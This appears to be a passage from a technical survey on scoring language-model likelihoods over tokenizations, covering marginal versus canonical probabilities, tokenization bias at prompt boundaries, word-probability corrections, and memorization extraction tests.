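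The obvious remedy is to compute the canonical term exactly and sample only the rest. Geh and colleagues found that their estimates were far from the canonical probability only when the sample did not include the canonical tokenization. Adding the canonical term separately prevents that failure, but the non-canonical remainder can still be underestimated. Importance-sampling estimates of the marginal gap are therefore more likely to be too small than too large.

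### A guaranteed lower bound

Pohl and colleagues compute a lower bound on the marginal instead of an unbiased estimate. They add up the probabilities of distinct tokenizations without dividing by anything, and the bound rises towards the marginal as they include more tokenizations.

The method works well if the largest terms are added early. In the paper's experiments, much of the non-canonical probability was on sequences that are almost canonical, so the sum starts with every tokenization that splits one canonical token in two. There are few of these, because a token of m characters can be split in at most m − 1 places, and the longest token in Llama 2's vocabulary has 16 characters. For "cab", these tokenizations are [ca, b] and [c, ab]. Adding their probabilities to the canonical 0.20 gives 0.23, which leaves out only the 0.005 of [c, a, b].

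The program then draws further tokenizations at random from the lattice, without repeats. It doesn't have to list them all, because it can draw random path numbers and use the path counts at the nodes to reconstruct the matching paths. It also limits the number of tokens, because a uniform draw mostly yields long sequences of very short tokens, which have very low probabilities. Drawing 10,000 tokenizations of a 300-letter sentence took just under a second on an ordinary processor, and the only remaining step was to score them with the language model.

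Pohl and colleagues compared this lower bound with look-ahead importance sampling, using 1,000 tokenizations for each method. They estimated the non-canonical part of the sum for answer options from three question sets and for candidate translations into German and Czech. Importance sampling gave an estimate below the lower bound, and therefore too low, for between 52% and 83% of the strings, depending on the model and dataset. It may have underestimated the sum for other strings too, because the bound itself falls short of the sum. They suspect that the proposal distribution draws improbable tokenizations too often. When they ranked tokenizations of the same string by their probability under the model and under the proposal, the rankings agreed only moderately, with average rank correlations between 0.58 and 0.80.

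The bound also has a limitation, because splitting canonical tokens can't move or remove a boundary between them. According to Geh and colleagues, Google's Gemma model gives the canonical tokenization of "tongueless", [tong, uel, ess], 47% of the word's probability and [tongue, less] 52%. No split of the canonical tokens produces [tongue, less], so the program would have to find it in the random phase. That is likely for a single word, but in a long document it mostly depends on chance.

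If a lower bound on the marginal is above a test's fixed threshold, the marginal is too, even when the canonical probability is below it. If the bound is below the threshold, the marginal could still be above it. Ruling that out takes an upper bound that is also below the threshold, and upper bounds are easy to compute for short strings. A partial tokenization is at least as probable as all its completions together, so the marginal of "cab" can't exceed 0.35, the total probability of the three tokens that can start it. Extending [c] and [ca] by one token lowers the limit to 0.25. This method becomes useless for a long text, because a partial sequence that is not extended past the first few tokens may be far more probable than the whole text.

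### One character at a time

To turn a token model into a character model, Vieira and colleagues process the text from left to right and track many tokenizations at once. At each point, the program holds token sequences that spell the text so far, including sequences whose last token extends past its end. The full set of these sequences is called the covering. For the unfinished string "Hello, worl", GPT-2's covering has 36,608 members, but 98% of the probability belongs to the one that ends in the token for "world".

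The probabilities in a string's covering add up to the chance that a generated text starts with that string. In the toy example, the covering of "c" contains [c], [ca] and [cab], whose probabilities sum to 0.35. The covering of "ca" contains [cab], [ca], [c, a] and [c, ab], whose probabilities sum to 0.28. The sum for "cab" is 0.235, which is again the marginal. Dividing each sum by the one before it gives a next-character probability, so the probability of "a" after "c" is 0.28/0.35 = 0.8.

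An exact covering can grow exponentially with the length of the text, so the practical version prunes it as a beam search does. It groups the sequences by their finished tokens and keeps only the K most probable groups at each character, so the running time is proportional to the text's length. With K = 2, the toy program drops [c, a] and [c, ab] after "ca" and ends with 0.22. On Wikipedia text, Vieira and colleagues compared the next-byte probabilities at smaller values of K with those at K = 128 and found that the error had mostly levelled off by K = 8. They expect to need much larger values for models trained on deliberately varied tokenizations, because those models spread their probability over more sequences.

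The sum over the sequences that survive pruning is another lower bound, but the product of the next-character probabilities can be too high. After pruning, the program divides by the total probability of the remaining sequences, so the denominator omits the pruned probability. In the toy case, the three factors are 0.35, 0.8 and 0.22/0.25, and their product is 0.246, above the true 0.235. An evaluator who needs a guaranteed lower bound should report the sum over the surviving sequences.

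Faster methods have appeared since, but they don't all compute the same thing. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that gets most of its speed by discarding every non-canonical sequence, meaning one the tokenizer could not produce. For byte-pair encoding, a sequence is canonical exactly when each pair of neighbouring tokens is, so the program can check validity pair by pair. This fixes the tokenization except in the last few bytes, where a small set of branches remains. For random 100-character passages, the method needed 0.72 more tokens of computation on average than ordinary tokenization, while a full covering would have needed about 2 × 10^30.

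Hayase and colleagues call their method exact except for the probability on non-canonical token sequences, which is what the marginal score adds to the canonical one. For a complete text with its end marker, the method counts only the canonical tokenization, so it returns the canonical probability. The method is useful when a text breaks off in the middle of a token, but it can't measure the difference between the marginal and canonical scores.

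Two papers from 2026 convert token models to bytes in order to train other models on the result. *Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface* (2026) uses a beam over tokenizations, as Vieira and colleagues do, and adds a threshold for dropping improbable paths. It reports that calls to the language model at token boundaries account for most of the computation. *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026) needs less computation because it reuses the probabilities from an ordinary run. It groups the vocabulary by first byte, which gives an exact distribution for the first byte of each token. For later bytes, it considers only single tokens that match so far and ignores the possibility that a shorter token ended and a new one began. Including those cases would take extra runs of the model, and their number can become unmanageable on long texts. The shortcut may be good enough for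 training, but it omits part of what an evaluator of the marginal wants to measure.

### Cost and access

The canonical score takes one forward pass. Chirkova and colleagues drew 30 tokenizations for each text of about 800 tokens. A dataset of at most 100 such texts took 24 to 48 hours on one graphics processor (GPU) with GPT-2, a small model, and 72 to 120 hours on a newer GPU with the 1.7-billion-parameter BLOOM. The beam method of Vieira and colleagues processed about 27 bytes per second with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and K = 8, so a page of 3,000 characters would take nearly two minutes.

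Pohl and colleagues save time by scoring finished tokenizations rather than drawing them from the model. Scoring a tokenization takes a single forward pass, while drawing one takes a sequential call for each token. With equal numbers of tokenizations, their method was 1.4 to 36.5 times as fast as importance sampling on the question sets, with the largest gains for the largest model. This computation is acceptable for a study of a few hundred passages, but it is harder to justify for routine scoring of a large benchmark unless the gap is likely to affect the result.

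Access to a model's probabilities limits these methods more than computation does. Look-ahead and beam methods need the probability of every next token that fits the text, after any sequence the program chooses. The lower bound needs only the probability of each token sequence the evaluator supplies. A service that accepts only text and does its own tokenizing can't provide even that, and one that returns only the top 20 candidates will omit most non-canonical tokens. Pohl and colleagues used only open models for this reason.

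With a closed model, an evaluator can still estimate a text's string-level probability under the service's sampling settings by generating many outputs and counting how often the text appears. A text with a probability of 1% would appear about 100 times in 10,000 outputs, giving a standard error of about 10% of the estimate. A text with a probability of one in a billion would almost certainly not appear at all, so this method can't measure its probability.

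## How large the difference is, and for which texts

On ordinary prose in a language that is common in the model's training data, summing over tokenizations improves the log-likelihood by a fraction of a percent. The improvement is larger on text unlike the training data, and a few rare words account for much of it. Over a long text, even a fraction of a percent can multiply the probability many times over, so how large the difference looks depends on whether it is reported as log-likelihood or probability.

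### Average gaps, 2021 to 2023

Cao and Rimell trained one English and one German model on news articles, then scored 200 to 500 documents from each of several sources. On English news like the training data, perplexity per word fell by 0.3%, from 22.62 to 22.56, when they summed over tokenizations. It fell by 0.8% on Wikipedia articles and by 1.9% on abstracts of scientific papers, from 179.20 to 175.87. For the German model, it fell by 0.2% on news and 0.9% on general web pages.

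Percentage changes in perplexity are easy to misread because perplexity is an exponential. Lowering the perplexity of the abstracts from 179.20 to 175.87 saves log2(179.20/175.87), or 0.027 bits per word. The abstracts took about 7.5 bits per word, so the log-likelihood improved by only 0.36%. For an abstract of 200 words, the saving is still 5.4 bits, which makes the marginal probability about 40 times the canonical one. For 200 words of news, the factor is 1.7.

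Chirkova and colleagues reported the gap as a percentage of log-likelihood, so their 2% is a difference more than five times as large as the 1.9% on scientific abstracts. They tested the smallest GPT-2, an English model with about 125 million parameters, and a 1.7-billion-parameter version of the multilingual model BLOOM. The table shows some of their results. The last column gives the ratio of marginal to canonical probability for a text of 1,000 characters, calculated from the gap per character.

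| Model and text | Gap, % of log-likelihood | Gap, bits per character | Factor over 1,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news | 0.30% | 0.0028 | 7 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia | 0.45% | 0.0050 | 32 |
| GPT-2, Twitter | 1.56% | 0.0307 | 1.7 billion |
| GPT-2, White House speeches | 1.99% | 0.0204 | 1.4 million |
| BLOOM, White House speeches | 0.23% | 0.0020 | 4 |
| BLOOM, Twitter | 1.32% | 0.0236 | 13 million |
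| BLOOM, French | 0.10% | 0.0008 | 1.7 |
| BLOOM, Urdu | 1.00% | 0.0088 | 450 |
| BLOOM, Basque | 1.31% | 0.0163 | 81,000 |
| BLOOM, Python code | 0.56% | 0.0029 | 7 |
| BLOOM, C++ code | 0.98% | 0.0059 | 60 |

Chirkova and colleagues describe the gap as less than 0.5% in most cases, but it is that small in only about half of their 16 combinations of model and text. BLOOM's gap tends to be larger for languages with less training data. It is at most 0.14% for French, Spanish and Vietnamese, and at least 1% for Basque and Urdu. Chinese is an exception, with a gap of 0.46% even though it has the most training data of the languages compared.

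On the same transcribed speeches, GPT-2's gap is ten times BLOOM's. The size of the gap therefore depends on the combination of model and text, so an evaluator can't measure it once for a type of text and reuse the figure for other models. All of these models are also years out of date, so the pattern across texts is probably a better guide to current models than the exact sizes.

### From percentages to factors

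If the gap is $g$ bits per character and the text has $n$ characters, the marginal probability is $2^{gn}$ times the canonical one. For GPT-2 on 1,000 characters of Wikipedia, the gap is 0.0050 × 1,000 = 5 bits, which is a factor of $2^5 = 32$. For the speeches, the gap is 20.4 bits, which is a factor of 1.4 million. Twitter has a smaller percentage gap than the speeches but a far larger factor, because GPT-2 uses almost twice as many bits per character for tweets as for speeches, and the percentage applies to that larger total.

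These factors multiply very small probabilities. At GPT-2's average rate on the speeches, 1,000 characters have a canonical probability of about 10^−308. Even if that probability were a million times larger, the model would never produce the text, so a factor of that size could not change the result of any test of what a model is likely to emit.

The factor also has a ceiling, because a probability can't exceed 1. Llama 1 30B continues the *Gatsby* sentence correctly with a canonical probability of 35.2%, so the factor for that sentence can be at most 2.8. For a passage with a canonical probability of 1 in 1,000, the factor can be at most 1,000 and is probably much smaller. The very large factors in the table are possible only for texts to which the model assigns a very low probability.

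The choice of score can still affect a comparison between texts. In bits per character, GPT-2's canonical score is 1.023 on the speeches and 0.942 on news, a difference of 0.081. Summing over tokenizations to get the marginal score reduces the difference to 0.064, so about a fifth of GPT-2's apparent disadvantage on speeches came from scoring a single tokenization. For both models, however, the canonical and marginal scores rank all the datasets in the same order.

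### A few rare words

The gap averages 5 bits per 1,000 characters, but most words add almost nothing to it. Chirkova and colleagues sorted the words of Wikipedia articles by how likely their sampling program, using GPT-2, was to pick the canonical tokenization.

| Probability of the canonical tokenization | Share of words | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.999 | 90% | larger, amphibians, resemble |
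| 0.99 to 0.999 | 6.1% | crocodiles, sailed |
| 0.9 to 0.99 | 2.2% | warships, Metoposaurus |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.7% | ironclad, Peltobatrachus |
| Below 0.5 | 0.7% | temnospondyls, semiaquatic |

If these probabilities are close to the words' canonical shares, a word in the top row adds less than 0.0015 bits to the gap and a word in the bottom row adds at least 1 bit, roughly 700 times as much. A thousand characters of English contain around 170 words, and on average just over one of these belongs in the bottom row. A passage with no such words may have almost no gap, while a passage about extinct amphibians may have a gap several times the average. The measurements for whole texts are consistent with this, since the gap varied widely between texts on the datasets with large average gaps.

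Gemma's canonical share of 47% for "tongueless" is a gap of 1.1 bits. Geh and colleagues also give a more extreme example, the apparently invented word "Hypnopaturist". Its canonical tokenization, [Hyp, nop, atu, rist], has a share of 0.04%, while [Hyp, no, patu, rist], which differs only in which token contains the second "p", has 99.5%. That is a gap of about 11 bits, so the canonical score understates the word's probability by a factor of 2,500.

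Such words are rare in typical test questions. Geh and colleagues estimated marginals for short texts from OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, using Gemma 2B, Llama 2 7B and Mamba, a 130-million-parameter model with a different architecture. They found no text whose marginal was meaningfully higher than its canonical probability.

Exact sums for very short strings show the same contrast without sampling error. Chirkova and colleagues added up the probabilities of every tokenization of "It's Friday today", and the canonical one accounts for more than 99.9% of the total. For "runspiration from quotes", which contains a made-up word, it accounts for about 55%.

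The cause is probably limited training on rare words. Byte-pair encoding gives frequent words one or two tokens, and that tokenization appears again and again in the training data. A rare word takes more tokens, which allows more alternatives, and the model has had few examples of the one the tokenizer produces. In GPT-2's results on Twitter, the sampling program picked a non-canonical tokenization for 2.2% of frequent words and 7.5% of rarer ones. The rarer words made up 40% of the text and about 70% of the non-canonical choices.

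Repeating a rare word may add little to the gap if the model keeps reusing the tokenization it first picked. Chatzi and colleagues looked for words with non-canonical tokenizations in long German translations generated by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. In 88% of cases, every later occurrence of the word had the same tokenization. Suppose a text contains "tongueless" ten times. If the model picked a tokenization independently each time, the gap would be 10.8 bits. If it always repeated its first pick, the whole text would have only two likely tokenizations, and the gap would stay at 1.1 bits. The number of different rare words in a text may therefore matter more than how often each occurs.

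Unusual formatting can have the same effect as unusual words. The passage about Robert Boulter, for which GPT-2's canonical share is 2.7%, is plain English apart from the actor's name. It comes from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles that puts spaces around punctuation and writes hyphens as "@-@". The most probable tokenizations that Vieira and colleagues list for the passage differ mainly in how they split line breaks, spaces and "@-@". Removing the markup might reduce the gap on such a text.

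### Why most whole samples are non-canonical

Most words have a canonical share close to 1, but most complete texts a model generates are non-canonical. Vieira and colleagues found that conditioning on canonical output saves about 1.4 bits per string for Llama 3.1 8B. That saving equals $-\log_2 Z$, where $Z$ is the canonicality rate, so $Z$ is about 2^−1.4, or 38%. The same calculation gives about 27% for the smallest GPT-2, 26% for the medium one, 44% for the large one, 35% for Llama 3.2 1B and 55% for Llama 3.2 3B. Larger models don't consistently have higher rates, since Llama 3.1 8B is well below Llama 3.2 3B.

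These rates are approximate. The program that checks whether two neighbouring tokens are canonical ignores the fact that real tokenizers first cut text at spaces and punctuation. Vieira and colleagues corrected the mistakes they found on a sample of text, but some may remain. They also limited GPT-2's samples to 1,024 tokens, and its true rates are likely to be lower.

Much of the apparent conflict comes from sample length. One non-canonical pair of neighbouring tokens makes the whole sample non-canonical. Chatzi and colleagues proved that adding tokens cannot make it canonical again, for byte-pair encoding and two other common kinds of tokenizer. If every sample had 256 tokens and the risk of an error were the same at each token, about one error per 265 tokens would bring the canonicality rate down to 38%. At the same error rate, a 10-token answer would be canonical 96% of the time.

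Measured rates fall as samples get longer. Geh and colleagues observed this in samples generated without a prompt. Vieira and colleagues found that the rate for GPT-2, whose samples tend to ramble, kept falling up to their length limit, while the rates for the Llama models levelled off after about 256 tokens.

The size of the gap also depends on the kind of text. A model sampled without a prompt produces the kinds of text that were in its training data, including code and many languages. Geh and colleagues found that a large majority of the non-canonical samples were not English, and that much of the material was code or text in languages that use Unicode characters. Most measurements of the gap use English prose, so they are more favourable to the canonical score than measurements on a model's unprompted output would be.

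The errors listed by Vieira and colleagues partly fit this explanation. For Llama 3.1 8B, the most frequent non-canonical pair is two of the wide spaces used in Chinese and Japanese typesetting. For the 1B model, the top three are runs of tabs and non-breaking spaces. Ordinary English words also appear. The smallest GPT-2, for example, sometimes produces "normalized" as [normal, ized] although the whole word is one token. Even the most frequent pair for the 8B model appears only about once per 100 samples, so very many different pairs must contribute to the low canonicality rate.

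Canonical shares near 1 are typical of single words and short answers, and they are largely compatible with low shares for long texts. A page of text can have a low canonical share even if nearly all of its words have high ones. For example, a gap of 5 bits per 1,000 characters gives a 1,000-character text a canonical share of 2^−5, or about 3%.

These numbers also allow a rough check of whether marginalizing or conditioning fits real text better. Marginalizing does if the average gap exceeds $-\log_2 Z$. WikiText strings average about 295 characters, so GPT-2's gap of 0.0050 bits per character comes to about 1.5 bits per string. Conditioning saves 1.9 bits for the same model, so it fits slightly better here. But the difference is too small to show which method is better, because the two studies gave the model different amounts of context and sampled estimates of the marginal tend to be too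 low. On Twitter, where the gap is six times as large, the marginal would fit better for any tweet longer than about 60 characters.

### Newer models and other languages

The gap measurements above all come from models with at most 7 billion parameters. For newer chat models, Chatzi and colleagues measured a related quantity, the share of outputs that are non-canonical. They had models translate Wikipedia texts of 30 to 300 characters from English, correct typing errors in them or rephrase them. For each language and task, they used 100 prompts and sampled 100 outputs per prompt. They also tested mathematics problems written in German, for which the models write out their reasoning. The table shows the percentage of non-canonical outputs from two open-weight models.

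| Language and task | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| English, rephrasing | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| English, correcting typing errors | 5.5% | 8.6% |
| French, translation | 3.5% | 8.6% |
| German, translation | 6.1% | 17.6% |
| German, mathematics | 22% | 29% |
| Swahili, translation | 18.6% | 37.2% |
| Turkish, translation | 27.6% | 44.4% |

For the rephrased texts, which are short, clean English, the average canonical share is above 99% for both models. The models produce non-canonical output much more often when they correct typing errors in English, perhaps because they sometimes copy all or part of a misspelled word. The high rates for German mathematics fit the explanation based on length, since written-out reasoning is longer than a translated sentence or two.

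These percentages also put a lower limit on the average gap. If 44.4% of Qwen's Turkish translations are non-canonical, their average canonical share is 55.6%, so the average gap is at least −log2(0.556), or 0.85 bits, because the average of the logarithms can't be closer to zero than the logarithm of the average. On average, a translation is therefore at least 1.8 times as probable as its canonical score implies. For Qwen's English rephrasings, the minimum is 0.01 bits, which is negligible. A fixed threshold that works well for English could miss more texts in Turkish, even with the same model and texts of similar length.

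Chatzi and colleagues tested only languages written in the Latin alphabet. They reasoned that in most other scripts, a token usually covers at most one character, which leaves few or no alternative tokenizations. But this depends on the vocabulary. BLOOM's was built for many languages, and its gap on Urdu is 1%. A language that the tokenizer barely covers might therefore have a smaller gap than one it covers moderately well, even if the model is worse at the first language.

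Commercial models produce non-canonical output too, as small open-weight models do. Most of the services in the study report only the number of tokens, so Chatzi and colleagues looked for identical texts with different token counts. On German tasks, they found such pairs from GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 mini and Claude 3 Haiku. They found none from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, although a few of its outputs (fewer than 1%) were non-canonical. With GPT-5 mini, at least 7% of prompts in Turkish and Swahili led to such a pair. Token counts miss different tokenizations of the same length, and they don't show the canonical share of any particular text.

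## Where the prompt ends and the answer begins

Most evaluations score an answer given a prompt. The evaluator encodes the prompt $x$ and the answer $y$ separately, joins the two token sequences and multiplies the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The result is the token-level conditional:

$$p_{\text{tok}}(y\mid x)=p(\tau(y)\mid\tau(x))$$

It is the probability that the answer's tokens come next, given that the tokens so far are exactly the prompt's. The string-level conditional is the probability that a text continues with the answer's characters, given that it begins with the prompt's:

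$$p_{\text{str}}(y\mid x)=\frac{P(\text{text begins with }xy)}{P(\text{text begins with }x)}$$

The token-level version requires a token to end where the prompt ends. The string-level version also counts texts in which one token runs across that point. The two likelihoods can differ by a factor of thousands or more, even for a text whose marginal gap is close to zero.

### A cut in the wrong place

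Vieira and colleagues gave GPT-2 the opening of a proverb, "In the kingdom of the blind, the". The model assigned a probability of 0.98 to the token for "one" with its leading space. When they added a space to the end of the prompt, the probability of "one" fell to 0.0000005, and the most likely completion began "ills of the world". GPT-2's tokenizer attaches a space to the word that follows it, so a separate space token hardly ever came before "one" in the training data.

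A cut inside a word has the same effect. *Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ended a prompt with "natural language processin" and found that the probability of "g" under Llama 3.2 1B was only 0.002. The tokenizer always encodes "processing" as one token, so during training the pair [process, in] appeared only where something other than "g" came next, which makes the cut evidence against the true continuation.

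Their figures also show why whole-text scores don't reveal the problem. The full phrase has a probability of 4.77 × 10^−8 with "processing" as one token and 1.58 × 10^−15 with [process, in, g]. The second number is about one 30-millionth of the first, so this tokenization contributes almost nothing to the marginal gap. Dividing 1.58 × 10^−15 by 0.002 gives the probability of the prompt's tokens, about 8 × 10^−13. This is also tiny compared with 4.77 × 10^−8, so nearly all texts that begin with these characters contain the single token. If these were the only two ways to write the prompt, the string-level probability of "g" would be above 0.9999.

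Hayase and colleagues measured the average effect by cutting 100,000 English documents at random characters and having OLMo2-1B, a small open model, predict the next character. That character took 6.94 bits under the token-level conditional and 0.87 under the string-level one. A single random cut therefore adds about 6 bits, slightly more than GPT-2's average marginal gap over 1,000 characters of Wikipedia.

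### Tokenization bias

This distortion is known as tokenization bias. Phan, Havasi and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Tokenization Bias in Language Models*, showed that even a perfectly trained model would have it. Their example is a random text made of the letters A and B, with the vocabulary A, B and AA. Suppose that A is followed by another A with probability 0.6 and by B with probability 0.4, and that after B the two letters are equally likely. (The numbers are invented.)

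The tokenizer works from left to right and always takes the longest token that fits, so "BAAB" becomes [B, AA, B]. A single [A] appears only when the next letter is B, since otherwise the tokenizer would have used [AA]. A perfect model therefore gives B a probability of 1 after the token [A]. When the prompt is "BA", which the tokenizer encodes as [B, A], the model always continues with B, although the correct probability of B is 0.4. More training data can't help, because the model's predictions about tokens are already correct.

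The correction goes back to the last token of the prompt that can't be part of a longer token, which here is [B]. After [B], the model's next-token probabilities are:

| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| [AA] | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 |
| [A] | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 |
| [B] | 0.5 |

The text continues with "A" if the next token is [AA] or [A], a total of 0.5. It continues with "AA" only if the next token is [AA], which has probability 0.3. Dividing 0.3 by 0.5 gives 0.6, the correct probability of a second A. In general, if $t$ stands for the tokens up to the safe point and $z$ for the prompt's remaining characters, the correction is

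$$p_{\text{str}}(y\mid x)=\frac{P(zy\mid t)}{P(z\mid t)}$$

For a longer string, the program adds up the probabilities of the canonical sequences in its covering (the token sequences that spell the string or run past its end). Phan, Amos and colleagues developed an efficient way to search for these sequences under byte-pair encoding in *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024). Their method improved results by 18% on tests in which a model fills in missing code, where prompts often stop in the middle of a token.

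The perfect model in the A and B example never produces a non-canonical sequence, so its error at the cut comes entirely from leaving out canonical sequences in which a token spans the cut. The bias therefore needs correcting whether or not non-canonical sequences should count. Phan, Havasi and colleagues set the probability of those sequences to zero and object to scoring models on tokenizations that did not appear in their training data. Vieira and colleagues include that probability in the sum. Both groups condition on the prompt's characters.

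### How often a natural prompt ends inside a token

English prompts usually don't end in the middle of a token. Tokens include the space before a word and usually don't extend past the end of the word, so a prompt that ends with a complete word and no trailing space ends at a token boundary. Chat prompts also end at a token boundary, because special marker tokens separate the user's message from the reply. If a vocabulary has tokens that span several words, a prompt without these markers can end in the middle of a token even when its last word is complete.

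Other kinds of text are more prone to this problem. Using seven tokenizers, Xu and colleagues found that 14% to 25% of word endings fall inside a token in Chinese, which has no spaces between words, and 3% to 38% in German, where they also counted the words inside compounds. In program code, at least half of the positions after punctuation marks were inside a token for every tokenizer except Gemma's, which had between 16% and 33%. For example, the Python line "def main():" ends in the single token "():".

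They then asked models to repeat a sentence and supplied the first part of the repetition, ending it at one of these positions. The task is trivial, but Qwen3-32B usually failed it. The table shows how often it continued correctly, with and without three remedies.

| Prompt | Chinese | German | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends inside a token | 15% | 16% | 5% |
| Shortened to the previous token boundary | 94% | 89% | 88% |
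| Program backs up one token | 99% | 83% | 94% |
| Byte-level conditional | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Larger models in the same family did no better, and some did worse. Xu and colleagues suggest that larger models have learned more thoroughly how the tokenizer splits text, and so give even less probability to a sequence it can't produce. If so, the problem will persist in newer models.

### Which word pays for the space

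Because a space is tokenized with the word after it, a word's tokens show where the word starts but not where it ends. Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*, compare "I was a mat in France" with "I was a matron in France". GPT-2 encodes "matron" as [mat, ron], so the product of the word's token probabilities cannot exceed the probability of [mat], even though "matron" makes more sense in the sentence.

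Suppose that after "I was a" the token [mat] has a probability of 0.001, and that [ron] follows it with a probability of 0.9. The usual calculation gives "mat" 0.001 and "matron" 0.0009. These add up to 0.0019, although all continuations that start with [mat] have a total probability of only 0.001, because the calculation counts "matron" twice, once as "matron" and once as "mat". Oh and Schuler prove that word probabilities computed this way can add up to more than 1.

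Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, arrived at the same correction at about the same time. Let $B$ be the set of tokens that start a new word, together with the end-of-text marker. The probability of a word $w$ after a context $c$ is

$$p(w\mid c)=p(\tau(w)\mid\tau(c))\times\frac{P(\text{next token in }B\mid c,w)}{P(\text{next token in }B\mid c)}$$

The numerator includes the probability of the boundary after the word. The denominator divides out the probability of the boundary before it, which the previous word's probability already includes. If a new word is certain to follow both "a" and "matron", "mat" now gets 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001 and "matron" keeps 0.0009. "Matron" is now the more likely of the two, and their total is 0.001, as it should be. The calculation needs no extra runs of the model.

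Over a whole sentence, each word's numerator cancels the next word's denominator, so the sentence's score hardly changes. A one-word answer has no next word, so the error remains. The opposite problem can occur when an answer ends inside a token. After "natural language", Llama 3.2 1B gives "processing" a probability of 0.788, but Xu and colleagues found that the tokens of "processin" get only 0.0000135, even though every text that continues with "processing" also continues with "processin". An evaluator has to decide whether a score should cover every text that continues with the answer's characters or only those in which the answer ends there.

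The correction has had a modest practical effect so far. Both papers applied it to studies that predict how long people take to read a word from its surprisal, the negative log of its probability. Pimentel and Meister found that it improved the fit slightly and did not change the conclusions of the earlier studies they repeated. Oh and Schuler found that it worsened the fit on two of the same collections of reading times, and suspect that the results differ because the two papers used different statistical models.

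Kiegeland and colleagues object to the formula. It classifies each token as starting a word or not, regardless of context, but a comma separates words in "end, he said" and not in "1,000". The definitions behind the formula also treat a name at the start of a text as a different word from the same name later on, because the first has no space before it. In their alternative, the researcher writes a rule that divides any string into units, and the program sums over the matching strings, as with the extra spaces in "Hale cited Levy". They tested several rules with GPT-2 on English eye-tracking data. Surprisal significantly improved predictions of how long a reader's first look at a word lasts when the rule counted the space after a word as part of it, but not when it counted the space before.

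### What an evaluator can do

The simplest precaution is to end the prompt at a token boundary. In English, this means deleting the prompt's trailing spaces and starting the answer with a space. For Chinese or code, the evaluator can encode the prompt and answer together and check that the prompt's tokens stay the same. If they change, the evaluator has to shorten the prompt, which removes some of the information the model was meant to have. A memorization test that cuts an already tokenized document between two tokens passes this check automatically. The end of the answer still needs separate treatment.

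*Mind the Gap* (2025) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions whose prompts end with "Answer:". The space after the colon went either in the prompt or in the same token as the answer letter. Moving the space changed accuracy by up to 11% and changed which model came first on one widely used benchmark. The penalty evidently doesn't cancel completely between the answer letters, even though they all follow the same cut.

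Another option is to encode the prompt and answer together and score the result. This removes the forced boundary, but a single token can then contain the end of the prompt and the start of the answer. With "processin" and "g", the prompt alone ends in two tokens, while the joint text ends in the single token [processing]. A program that skips as many tokens as the prompt has on its own has nothing left to score and gives "g" a probability of 1. If it instead counts all of [processing] as the answer, it includes characters from the prompt in the answer's score. Dividing the joint text's probability by that of the prompt's own tokens gives about 60,000, which can't be a probability because it exceeds 1.

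An evaluator who only wants to rank answers to one prompt can avoid the division by comparing the probabilities of the full texts, prompt and answer together, because the correct denominator, the probability that a text begins with the prompt, is the same for every answer. This leaves the difference between the answers' marginal gaps, provided that each text includes a marker for where the answer ends.

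Backing up one token, also called token healing, is mainly used when the model generates an answer. The program deletes the prompt's last token and has the model choose a replacement from the tokens that begin with the deleted characters. This fixes the proverb with the trailing space. It fails on "Hello, worl", which GPT-2's tokenizer ends with [wor, l]. After [wor], the most likely token beginning with "l" is [l] again, and the model then writes "worlwide".

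Backing up further doesn't reliably help. In the test with random cuts, Hayase and colleagues found that OLMo2-1B predicted the next character correctly 29% of the time with no remedy, 72% after backing up one token, 76% after two and 75% after four. They believe that longer back-ups often lead the model to rewrite the end of the prompt in non-canonical tokens. Byte-level conditionals raised accuracy to 82%. Backing up also gives no easy way to compute the probability of a particular continuation, so it's of little use for likelihood scores.

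With the conversion methods described earlier, an evaluator can compute the string-level quantity directly from byte-level conditionals. Some error remains because the methods of Hayase and colleagues and of Phan, Amos and colleagues omit non-canonical sequences, and the beam search of Vieira and colleagues omits whatever it prunes. In the repetition task, the method of Hayase and colleagues needed on average no more than about 1.2 extra forward passes. The evaluator still has to specify where the answer ends, for example by including the space or punctuation mark after it.

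Retraining a model to read and write single bytes would remove token boundaries, but the evaluator would then be measuring a different model. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes converting a 27-billion-parameter model this way. In a pilot run on 198 difficult science questions, the converted model answered 120 correctly, compared with 170 for the original.

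## Memorization tests

Memorization tests normally cut a training passage between two tokens, which avoids the problem at the prompt boundary. But they score a single tokenization of the continuation, so they could miss text that a model is likely to produce.

### Discoverable and probabilistic extraction

A model has memorized a text if training on the text led it to give the text an unusually high probability. Extraction means getting the model to output what it has memorized.

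The most common test is discoverable extraction. The evaluator splits a training passage into a prefix and a suffix of fixed length and prompts the model with the prefix. The model continues by greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. The suffix counts as extractable if the output matches it exactly. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) gives the example of a training document that contains "My phone number is 555-6789". If the model continues "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable.

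Greedy decoding gives the same output every time, so a success shows that anyone who has the prefix can get the suffix in one attempt. A failure shows much less, because the true suffix may be almost as likely as the output. Llama 1 13B gives the true continuation of one *Gatsby* passage a probability of 14.3%, but greedy decoding produces a slightly different continuation with a probability of 14.8%, so the test records a failure.

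Probabilistic extraction instead measures the extraction probability, the chance that the model generates the exact suffix from the prefix under given sampling settings. In their study of books, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues used 50-token prefixes and suffixes and sampled from the 40 most likely tokens at each step. They counted a passage as extracted if its extraction probability was at least 0.1%, which means an average of at least one exact match per 1,000 attempts.

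This probability is more informative about privacy risk than a yes-or-no result. Someone who wants a phone number can repeat the prompt, and a number with an extraction probability of 0.1% will appear within 3,000 attempts about 95% of the time. A number is therefore not shown to be safe just because greedy decoding fails to produce it.

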